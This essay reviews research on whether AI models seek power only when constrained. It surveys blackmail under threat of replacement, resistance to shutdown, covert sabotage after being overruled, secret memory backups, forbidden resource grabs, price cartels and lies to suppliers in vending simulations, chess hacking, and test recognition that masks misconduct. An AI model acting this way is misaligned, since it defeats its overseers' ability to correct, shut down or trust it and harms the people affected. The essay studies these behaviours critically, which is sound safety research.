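Barnett replied that people mostly learn social behavior from their culture, which discourages dishonesty because dishonesty usually fails. When cheating works, it spreads, as it did when students began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and institutions then have to adapt. He expects AIs facing similar problems to develop similar norms. The school example supports his claim that incentives matter, but it also supports Byrnes's worry, because many students with presumably ordinary human motives broke the rules as soon as they had an easy way to.

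The best evidence from people for the view that only constraint leads to power-seeking comes from Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016), in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*. They distinguished power as influence over others from power as autonomy, meaning freedom from others' influence. In nine studies across Europe, the United States and India, they found that people's desire for power reflected a wish for autonomy. Gaining autonomy satisfied the desire, but gaining influence over others did not.

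If AIs sought power only because they were constrained, giving them freedom might well satisfy them. But a paperclip maximiser wants resources such as steel to make paperclips, and autonomy alone wouldn't provide those resources. Complete autonomy, like complete security, would also mean that people could no longer retrain an AI or shut it down.

The comparison with humans may be closer for AI systems that learn from human writing. Another commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggested that early advanced AIs might pick up humanlike personalities from their training data, and that heavy mistrust might bring out frustrated, sycophantic or deceptive ones. Such a system could react badly to confinement even if resisting didn't advance its goals. The same training might also give it some of the human reluctance to steal, which Barnett's paperclip maximiser lacks.

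## What AI models do when threatened with shutdown or replacement

Since 2025, researchers have tested how language models behave when threatened with shutdown or replacement. These tests bear directly on whether AI systems seek power only when constrained, because experimenters can add or remove the threat, or keep it and change something else.

The best-known study of how models respond to the threat of shutdown or replacement is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models in simulated office work. In its blackmail scenario, the model manages email for a fictional company and reads that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs.

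### Threats and conflicting goals

A model in this position might act to keep running, or to protect a goal that its successor would drop. Some versions of the scenario gave the model such a goal, for example promoting the long-term interests of the United States. The researchers also tried to separate the two motives. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) summarises the study as finding that models used blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals.

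In the most informative version of the study, the model had no explicit goal, and its only conflict with the company was its planned replacement. According to the emails, the new system would have exactly the same goals but perform better. Most models still blackmailed the executive, according to a passage from the study that a reader quoted in a comment on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

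An agent that cared only about its goals should not have minded being replaced by a successor that would pursue them just as well. Hryszko concludes that the models were reacting to a threat to themselves. That would fit the constraint-only view better than the convergence view, which holds that survival matters because it serves some further goal.

The models' written reasoning suggests other explanations too. Some models doubted that the new system really had the same goals. Such doubt alone could motivate a model to resist. If it values its goal at 100 points and sees a 20 percent chance that its successor will drop that goal, its expected loss from stepping aside is 20 points. Other models reasoned that because they had been good for the company, shutting them down must be bad for it. Some asserted without argument that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that allowed it.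 Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

If AI models seek power only when constrained, they should behave well when they face neither a threat nor a conflict. Hryszko describes a 2025 study by Gomez that adapted the scenario for 10 models. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, sometimes used the sensitive information as leverage even when they faced no goal conflict and no imminent threat to their autonomy. Attributing this behavior to the possibility that the company would replace them later would make the claim impossible to test on current systems, because every model now in use could be replaced later.

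Hryszko's own experiment kept the threat of replacement but varied how the company treated the model. In every version, the model learned about the affair and its own upcoming replacement, and had the same goal and available actions. One version added neutral facts about the company. Another told the model that its colleagues had valued its judgment for 18 months. A third told it that its colleagues had doubts about AI and that a performance review would decide its future role. The table shows the share of runs in which the model used blackmail or other coercion, such as sabotage. Each figure is based on 200 runs.

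| Model | Neutral facts | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Trust more than halved Gemini's rate of misbehavior, although the company was still about to replace the model. Distrust made no clear difference, even though it added a second threat. The other models misbehaved too rarely for the experiment to detect an effect on their actions, but trust cut the share of Claude Opus 4's runs with strategic private reasoning from 80 to 40 percent.

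The trust message also told the model that nobody was testing it, so either statement could have caused the drop. Claude Opus 4's 2 percent is also far below the 96 percent in Anthropic's study. Hryszko used a simpler scenario, in which the model replied only once, and thinks developers may have trained against this behavior since then. A threat of replacement can produce blackmail in nearly every run or almost none, depending on the details.

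### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

Palisade Research tested whether models would interfere with their own shutdown, a simpler response to a threat than blackmail. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the results. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

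Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2 percent in o3 and none in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67 percent of runs when also told that the shutdown mattered more than the current task, and in 2 percent when told that the instruction to allow it took priority over "literally any other instruction". But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 percent. Palisade varied both the instruction's wording and where it appeared, which may explain the discrepancy.

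Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected the models were confused about which instruction to follow. The user had asked for answers to the maths problems, and a shutdown would stop the model from submitting them. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. Each figure in the table comes from 1,000 runs.

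| Situation | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini and its machine will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown only after Gemini submits its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate in this test is probably below about 0.3 percent. The researchers warn that resistance could return in a modified version of the test, and Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well when the researchers tried them. But the model showed no sign of a strong drive to survive when it learned that it would be wiped, which is when such a drive should have appeared.

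Gemini's reasoning also suggested that it failed to comply because of its task. Whenever it failed to comply after the basic instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish its work or avoid losing its progress. In 89 percent of those cases, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A comment defending the analysis compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Many players would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle.

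These models behaved much like Russell's coffee robot. LeCun had said that the robot would lose its interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee, and all three models accepted shutdown once they had finished the maths. This supports the convergence view's explanation of self-preservation, because an ordinary task was enough to give the models a reason to resist shutdown. It also shows that this motive can disappear once the task is finished.

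Readers of the post disagreed about how reassuring this is. One argued that safety researchers fear exactly this reasoning, since a model that sees shutdown as an obstacle to one task could see it as an obstacle to almost any task. Clarifying the instructions would fix this case but not others. The reply distinguished a model that adopts the goal people give it from one with a lasting goal of its own. The first kind is much easier to control if people can choose its goals and state in plain language which rules come first.

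The critic is right that the convergence view never required an instinct for survival. But the experiment also shows that these models gave more weight to a clear instruction than to finishing the task, whereas Russell's robot had no instructions to weigh. Thorstad makes a related point about a theorem by Elliott Thornley. According to the theorem, under six conditions, an agent that can influence its own shutdown will reliably prevent it whenever it prefers the outcome it expects from continuing to run. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who wants to eat something disgusting he has found on a walk but drops it when asked. The dog's preference for eating it doesn't take requests into account, so it doesn't determine what he will do once Thorstad makes one.

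Thorstad thinks Palisade's results are weak evidence of catastrophic risk. No serious harm was at stake, the study used a single task, and most of the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models. These are fair objections to using the results to forecast disaster. Still, three of the most capable models usually resisted unless they were told not to, and people who deploy a model can't anticipate every instruction it will need.

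Other work gives mixed evidence on whether models resort to sabotage only when prompts stress their task. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the model's goal, and that businesses' real prompts almost never stress it. The same article describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had had friendly interactions with, even though the prompts did not stress any goal. Gemini's own survival was not at stake, so neither self-preservation nor an emphasised task explains its behaviour, which may have been an imitation of human loyalty.

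### Giving models another option

If threatened models misbehave because they see no acceptable alternative, offering one should reduce the misbehavior. Gomez tested this by giving models a way to raise concerns through a channel controlled by someone outside the dispute. Hryszko reports that blackmail across the 10 models fell from 38.73 percent to 1.21 percent, even though the company hadn't freed the models or promised to keep them. In terms of the threshold rule, the channel improved the models' benign alternative while giving them little new power. Alternatively, some models may have treated the scenario as a puzzle and assumed the channel was the intended solution.

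In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4 similarly strongly preferred to argue for its continued existence by ethical means, but turned to misconduct when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) cites this behavior as one reason for the company's promise to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. The other reasons are that some users value particular models, that researchers still have much to learn from old ones, and, most speculatively, that retirement might matter to the models' own welfare.

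Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were mostly neutral about its retirement and included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

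The effect of promising to keep a model's weights depends on the model's goals. A stored model isn't running, so storage doesn't help it finish its work or stop a successor with different values. The promise should matter most if the model aims to avoid permanent deletion as an end in itself, but in the DeepMind test, the prospect of being wiped made no difference.

A channel for objections may also fail to stop a model from acting on its own once people have rejected its objection. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to alter another model. The assistant had objected on welfare grounds, but the project lead overruled it and restricted its right to post in the discussion. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly, without permission, in another 8. One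 other model acted secretly in one run, and the remaining ten never did, though they sometimes intervened openly.

Nobody in this scenario threatened to shut the assistant down, and it had already given its view. It did not have the power to decide, and people could give it that power only by giving up control of the experiment. The figures don't show how common such sabotage is, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce it and refined this one partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

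### Desperation and pressure

A threat might change a model's behavior without the model calculating how it affects its goals. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity on them. They then averaged the activity for each emotion and compared the averages to find each emotion's characteristic pattern. They could strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model was working, a technique called steering. The patterns affect what the model does, but they don't show that it feels anything.

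In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers ran the blackmail scenario on an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5. The desperation pattern spiked as the model reasoned that only minutes remained and decided to blackmail the executive, then subsided when it went back to routine email. When the researchers left the patterns unchanged, the model blackmailed in 22 percent of runs. Strengthening the desperation pattern raised the rate, and strengthening the calm pattern lowered it. Because the researchers changed the patterns directly, this is evidence that desperation helps cause the blackmail.

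Other emotions had less obvious effects. A moderate increase in anger led to more blackmail, but a large one led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with no leverage. Weakening the pattern for nervousness also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant. Making a model feel secure might therefore have side effects if it reduced caution along with desperation.

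These results favor the idea that relieving pressure on a model makes it safer, but shutdown is only one source of pressure. The desperation pattern also appeared when Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was using up its text limit, and it rose each time the model failed a programming task with no honest solution. Steering toward desperation made the model cheat more on such tasks. An AI with full legal freedom would still face hard problems and deadlines, so freedom alone would not prevent desperation.

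*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,874 simulated tasks to compare six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to the model's survival and the prospect of more power. In each task, the model can use a safe tool or a harmful one that the rules clearly forbid. The safe tool always returns an error, which the model learns is not its fault. The model then receives increasingly insistent messages to finish the task, over as many as twelve steps.

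All six forms of pressure made models more likely to choose the harmful tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score under pressure, at 79 percent, and o3 had the lowest. One form of pressure was the prospect of more power, and its effect is the most telling result for the question of constraint, because removing restrictions would not remove that temptation.

The design exaggerates the effect of pressure, however. The model keeps failing as the messages become more insistent, so either the repeated failure or the messages could lead it to use the harmful tool, which is the only one that can complete the task. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent names but kept the same descriptions and warnings, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. The names should not have mattered if the model was carefully weighing the consequences.

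### Why newer models score better

Models have improved sharply on the original blackmail test. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly. The scenario still threatens them with replacement, so a threat is not enough to make every model misbehave. This is consistent with the constraint-only view, which holds that a restriction is necessary for power-seeking, but it shows that developers can get good behavior in this test without lifting any restriction.

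In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated what had gone wrong with Claude 4. Its safety training was almost entirely conversations, with hardly any examples of the model using tools to act by itself. They think that in the blackmail scenario, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in such a story would.

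Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models may act against people who threaten them partly because machines in fiction so often do. Two findings support this. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. And training a model on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. If the explanation is right, the link between captivity and rebellion is real in these systems, but they learned it from human writing, and developers could weaken it by changing their training data.

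When Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios similar to the test, in which an AI resisted temptation, its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user who faced a dilemma, worked equally well. The researchers prefer this method because training on close copies of a test can improve a model's score without improving its behavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such copies, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

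A model may also score well because it has recognised the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated assessment. In the blackmail scenario, it reasoned that the situation was "specifically designed to see if I'll compromise my ethics", according to CivAI's *Situational awareness can look a lot like alignment*. Haiku 4.5 reasoned similarly. Anthropic withheld the full results of these tests from its published report on Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, because it didn't trust them to represent behavior in a real emergency. It is therefore odd to count Haiku 4.5 as the first in a series of models with perfect scores.

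Researchers can partly correct for this by suppressing the internal patterns that go with suspicion. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that these patterns, including one for "fake or suspicious content", had grown stronger during training. Lynch and colleagues write that suppressing them raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 percent, so awareness of the test was hiding some misconduct. The corrected rate is still far below Opus 4's, but the model may have kept some suspicion, and the suppression may have disturbed other parts of its reasoning.

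Awareness of being tested can also increase misconduct. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown because it treated resistance as the goal of the exercise. In 12 of the 20 laboratory runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspicion mattered.

Lynch and colleagues also describe a case from 2026 that is hard to explain as an attempt to finish a task. Gemini was running as an autonomous agent with instructions to comply gracefully with a shutdown, and its operator asked it to wind up its work. Gemini first made a public backup of its memory. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it secretly made another, and its reasoning referred to its "own continuity". Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn in *Lessons from a Chimp*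 (2025) against building theories on anecdotes, and this case came from a deliberate search for failures. But the case shows that a plain instruction to accept shutdown, which worked in most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs, is not always enough.

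## What AI models do with resources, latitude and no threat

Blackmail and shutdown tests show what a model does when it is threatened and has few options. They provide little evidence about what the same model would do with plenty of resources and no threat, where the predictions of the constraint-only view and the convergence view differ most. Some researchers have studied this case by putting models in small simulated worlds and varying the models' resources. Others have let a model act freely, either with no task or with a business to run.

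A model that collects money after being told to maximise its money is following instructions. The same behavior from a model with no instructions would be much better evidence about the model's own motives.

### Taking more than enough

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tests whether models stop taking forbidden resources once they have enough. Four copies of one model play a game of 13 turns. Each copy uses one unit of power per turn and shuts down for good if it runs out, so it needs about 12.5 units to reach the end. It can draw on a shared battery or tap a city grid that yields 10 units at a time. The prompt forbids tapping the grid, explains that it powers hospitals and homes, and calls its use "a major ethical violation".

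In the scarce version, each copy starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10, so all four can survive if each draws 2.5. Each copy starts with 15 units in the moderate version and 30 in the abundant one, so no copy needs to draw any power in either. The table gives the average number of times the four copies tapped the grid, over 10 games in each version.

| Model | Scarce | Moderate | Abundant |
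|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 34.3 | 24.7 |
| o4-mini | 34.2 | 30.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.3 | 27.6 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 21.0 | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.4 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average of all 11 models | 14.4 | 13.4 | 11.2 |

In the abundant version, the four copies of o4-mini started with 120 units between them and needed 50. They took another 296, mostly from the hospitals' grid. If models took forbidden resources only out of need, the last column would be close to zero, but abundance lowered the average by only 22 percent. This fits the weakest version of the constraint-only view, in which pressure adds to a tendency that exists anyway. A defender of the strongest version could argue that the ban on the grid is a restriction, but lifting it would make the tapping legal without reducing the power the hospitals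 lose.

However, the instructions in the prompt made survival the agents' primary goal. Some agents may also have misjudged what they needed to survive. In one log, a copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash had 16 units on the fifth turn and described this as "dangerously low", although it needed at most nine to finish the game.

The wording of the prompt also mattered more than the supply of power. Mohammadi and Yavari added a short passage telling the agents that they would feel guilty after tapping the grid and satisfied after sharing power. In the abundant version, the passage cut Gemini's taps from 24.7 to 2.7 and Qwen's from 19.7 to 1.8. In the scarce version, it cut Qwen's taps only from 31.3 to 20.8, so scarcity did make tapping harder to reduce.

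Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever touched the grid, even in the scarce version, where only 45 percent of its copies survived. All of them could have survived by sharing the battery equally. The threat of running out was not enough to make this model seek power in forbidden ways, while o4-mini did so even when resources were plentiful.

### Settling down or exploring

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no goal in most of their experiments. They adapted Sugarscape, a classic computer simulation of a society living off a scattered resource. The agents move around a 30-by-30 grid and pick up energy. They can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what it has. The prompt includes these rules and the fact that an agent without energy dies, but it contains no instruction to survive.

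In a world with two rich patches of energy, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini stopped exploring once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit of 60. Agents running on GPT-4o kept exploring, even though moving used two units of energy and staying put used one. GPT-4.1-mini looks like the modest agent in the computing-power example. But the population limit had removed the main use for extra energy, so even an agent with a large appetite might have stopped.

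Exploring can uncover new options, but it is not power-seeking in itself. Masumori and Ikegami report where the GPT-4o agents went, but not whether they ended up controlling more than the agents that stayed at home. Hoarding fits the definition of power-seeking better. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of AI agents, classifies an action as power-seeking if it aims mainly at control, influence or resources beyond what short-term survival requires, and as self-preservation if it aims mainly to avoid imminent death or loss. By this rule, an agent that taps the grid when it already holds 30 units is seeking power.

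The rule also applies to an earlier experiment by Masumori and Ikegami, in which each agent was alone. GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, though moving at every step would have used only 400. This is about as close as current experiments come to the sole agent in an empty world, and the agent kept gathering with no one to threaten it. However, there was little else to do in that world, so we can't tell whether the model would have preferred more energy to some other way of spending its time.

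Under extreme scarcity, the models diverged. Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to find. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 percent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials. Under the rule above, an attack in these conditions counts as self-preservation, so it is evidence of how models act under pressure rather than when they are free to act.

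Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks evidence of "genuine survival instincts", which goes too far. They don't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per model. When they added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent, which they take as a sign that the original attacks were in earnest. With six trials each, though, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 12 comparisons. A model that acts out whatever story the prompt suggests would also behave this way. A general survival instinct should have made Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of the trials, hesitate when told to fetch treasure across a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly, but it obeyed every time.

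### When harming others has a price

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) studies five small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, that earn energy by answering exam questions and use it up with every word they generate. Larger models use more energy per word. An agent that runs out shuts down until another agent donates some energy. In the competitive version, the researchers prompt each agent to maximise its own energy.

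Scarcity had mixed effects. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs, from 12 a round to 6, the three smallest models still survived all 30 rounds of the competitive version. Qwen3-8B lasted 9.2 rounds on average instead of 14.0, but Qwen3.5-9B lasted 7.2 instead of 5.2. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied too much between runs for either change to mean much. In the cooperative version, two of the small models earned more per unit of energy when jobs were scarce, possibly because a shorter list took less thought to read.

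In a separate experiment with the usual number of jobs, an agent could spend 10 units to cancel the reward for any job, which would hurt whoever had chosen it. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times across the five competitive runs. Sabotage also used up a turn in which the agent could have earned several hundred units, so even a selfish agent would usually have done better to avoid it.

The same models behaved worse when doing so took little effort. Before each round, every agent recommended a job to every other agent. In the competitive version, agents more often steered several rivals toward the same job, which would have split the reward between them. They were making recommendations anyway, so giving bad advice took no extra effort. The threshold rule predicts this pattern.

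Hansen and colleagues also ran a version in which energy was abundant. When they stopped deducting more energy per word from larger models, all five agents earned more than they used and none shut down. The competitive agents still took a job in at least 97 percent of rounds, even though they no longer needed to in order to survive. They had instructions to maximise energy, so this result can't show that they sought more for reasons of their own. In the cooperative version, the agents stopped donating entirely, apparently because none of them needed reviving.

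### Models with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, came closer to testing what a model does for its own reasons. The prompt told each model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The model then ran for ten cycles, starting each with a note it had written to itself in the previous cycle. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually only replied to the model's messages. Szeider ran six models three times each.

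OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six of their runs. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three of its runs on philosophical questions about its own nature. Others experimented on themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, predicted its first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In none of the 18 runs did a model ask for more capabilities, complain about its tools or try to keep running after the session ended.

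In one run, o3 designed a variant of a search algorithm based on the behavior of ants and wrote a program to test it, but it had no means of running code. This extra power would plainly have helped with the project, and o3 could have asked the operator for it in one message. It didn't ask, and instead traced through the program step by step in text and found four bugs. The run does not refute the claim that power is useful for most goals, but it is a small piece of evidence against inferring that models will seek power because it is useful.

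A run of Opus 4.1 gives similar evidence. The operator said that their exchange could not go on for ever, "since I'm mortal". The model wrote that wasted cycles could not be recovered, and then that scarcity might give the exchange more meaning, but it did not ask for more cycles.

The test gave the models little opportunity or reason to seek power, though. They had no money, no internet access and no servers to rent, so they could have gained resources only by asking. According to the prompt, the system would also restart them automatically after each cycle, so they had little reason to try to keep themselves running. Eighteen runs without a request are also too few to rule out a rare tendency. If models like these asked for more power in 15 percent of runs, a set of 18 runs would still contain no requests about one time in 20.

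The result is consistent with both views. The constraint-only view predicts it. The convergence view is about agents with goals, and a model that spends ten cycles on whatever interests it may have no lasting goal that power would help it achieve. The result is harder to reconcile with the view that current models have a general tendency to seek resources in every situation.

### Models told to make money

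The best evidence about models with wide latitude comes from business simulations. In *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents over long periods, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds its own suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the instruction to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the aim as measuring whether an agent can stay reliable over a very long task, so any evidence about power-seeking is a by-product.

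Models have become much better at Vending-Bench. Claude World reported a record average of $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Some models have achieved their results by means that would be illegal for a real business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three other Anthropic models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and less often. The other behaviors returned in the next model Andon Labs wrote about, Claude Fable 5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, in "a dependent relationship where I control the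 supply chain". In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, is a Ukrainian news report on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Each model ran a vending machine on the same tourist street in San Francisco and could email the other two models and its "management". Management answered every message by saying that it might or might not act, and it never did.

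All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, waited until the others had agreed, and then charged $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus complained to Sol but said it would not report the trick, which it considered competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus matched the price, Sol wrote to the management demanding that Opus be fined or disqualified.

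TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs tested Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 in September. These models did not collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

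Fable 5's plan to control a competitor is evidence for instrumental convergence, because nobody had asked it to do this and it sought control only as a way to make more money. Collecting money doesn't count as evidence here, since the instruction set money as the goal. The instruction contained no threat, so the plan counts against the strongest version of the constraint-only view.

The model's rivals competed with it for the same customers, but that is scarcity, not an imposed restriction. A better defense of the view that AIs seek power only when constrained is that the model was following orders. "Do whatever it takes" encourages a model to be ruthless, and one that obeys may have no wish for power once the task is over. If so, the danger lies partly in the instruction, and companies could reduce it by writing better ones. But a company with competitors has a strong incentive to ask its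 agents for as much profit as possible, so this source of power-seeking would remain even if AIs faced no threats.

The instruction can't be the whole explanation either, because Opus 4.8 received much the same task as the models before and after it and behaved better. Training evidently affects what a model will do to pursue an open-ended goal. Good behavior may also reduce profits, since the post about Opus 4.8 is subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", but one model isn't enough to establish a trade-off.

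Models may also treat a simulated business as a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it. The model thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were test questions. It was partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and unpredictable refund requests. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished 12th. We can't infer much from such a run about whether the model would treat real suppliers well or badly.

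Models have so far accumulated less when running real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses on its page had made at most four sales each and were losing money, so a model may have a reason to gather resources but be bad at it.

### Breaking rules to finish a task

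Models that faced no threat have also cheated at much narrower tasks. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models played chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games, and DeepSeek R1 did something that the researchers counted as a hack in 8 percent. The models were unlikely to reach their goal honestly, and some cheated more when told that normal play could not win. But the researchers also counted some unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, when it might equally have been playing badly.

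Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that year that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An agent might do this because something threatened it, or because escaping helped with its assigned task. These incidents can't be counted as support for either view without evidence about the cause.

### Anecdotes, role-play and missing controls

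Many of these findings are open to the criticisms that Summerfield and colleagues make of research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Herb Terrace was training another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest sentence was 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. Terrace reviewed recordings of his sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

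Anecdotes are limited evidence of how AI models behave. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing, because the model could not browse. Fable 5's remark about the supply chain is also an anecdote. It shows that the model can produce such a plan, but not how often it does. The figure of 9 cartels in 12 runs is better evidence because it includes the number of runs.

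A second problem is that the models may be playing a role. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster is little evidence of how he behaves at home. This objection is strongest for Masumori and Ikegami's experiment with two starving agents on a grid, where one sentence about a game may have changed what GPT-4o did. It also applies to findings that seem reassuring. Szeider's prompt described the model as "designed for continuous exploration", so the model may have written philosophy because such a character would.

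If a company puts a model in charge of real purchasing and tells it to maximise profit, however, suppliers lose the same amount of money whether the model wants profit or is only playing a ruthless trader. The role-play explanation does change the prediction for other situations, because a model that is playing a role can stop when someone gives it a different one.

The studies differ most in their controls. The Energy Society is well controlled because each experiment changes one feature and uses the same five sets of jobs. Mohammadi and Yavari also compare the same models under the same rules with different amounts of power, so their finding about abundance is stronger evidence than the individual logs. Vending-Bench has no comparable control for the instruction. Andon Labs compares models with each other, which can show that one is more ruthless than another but not why.

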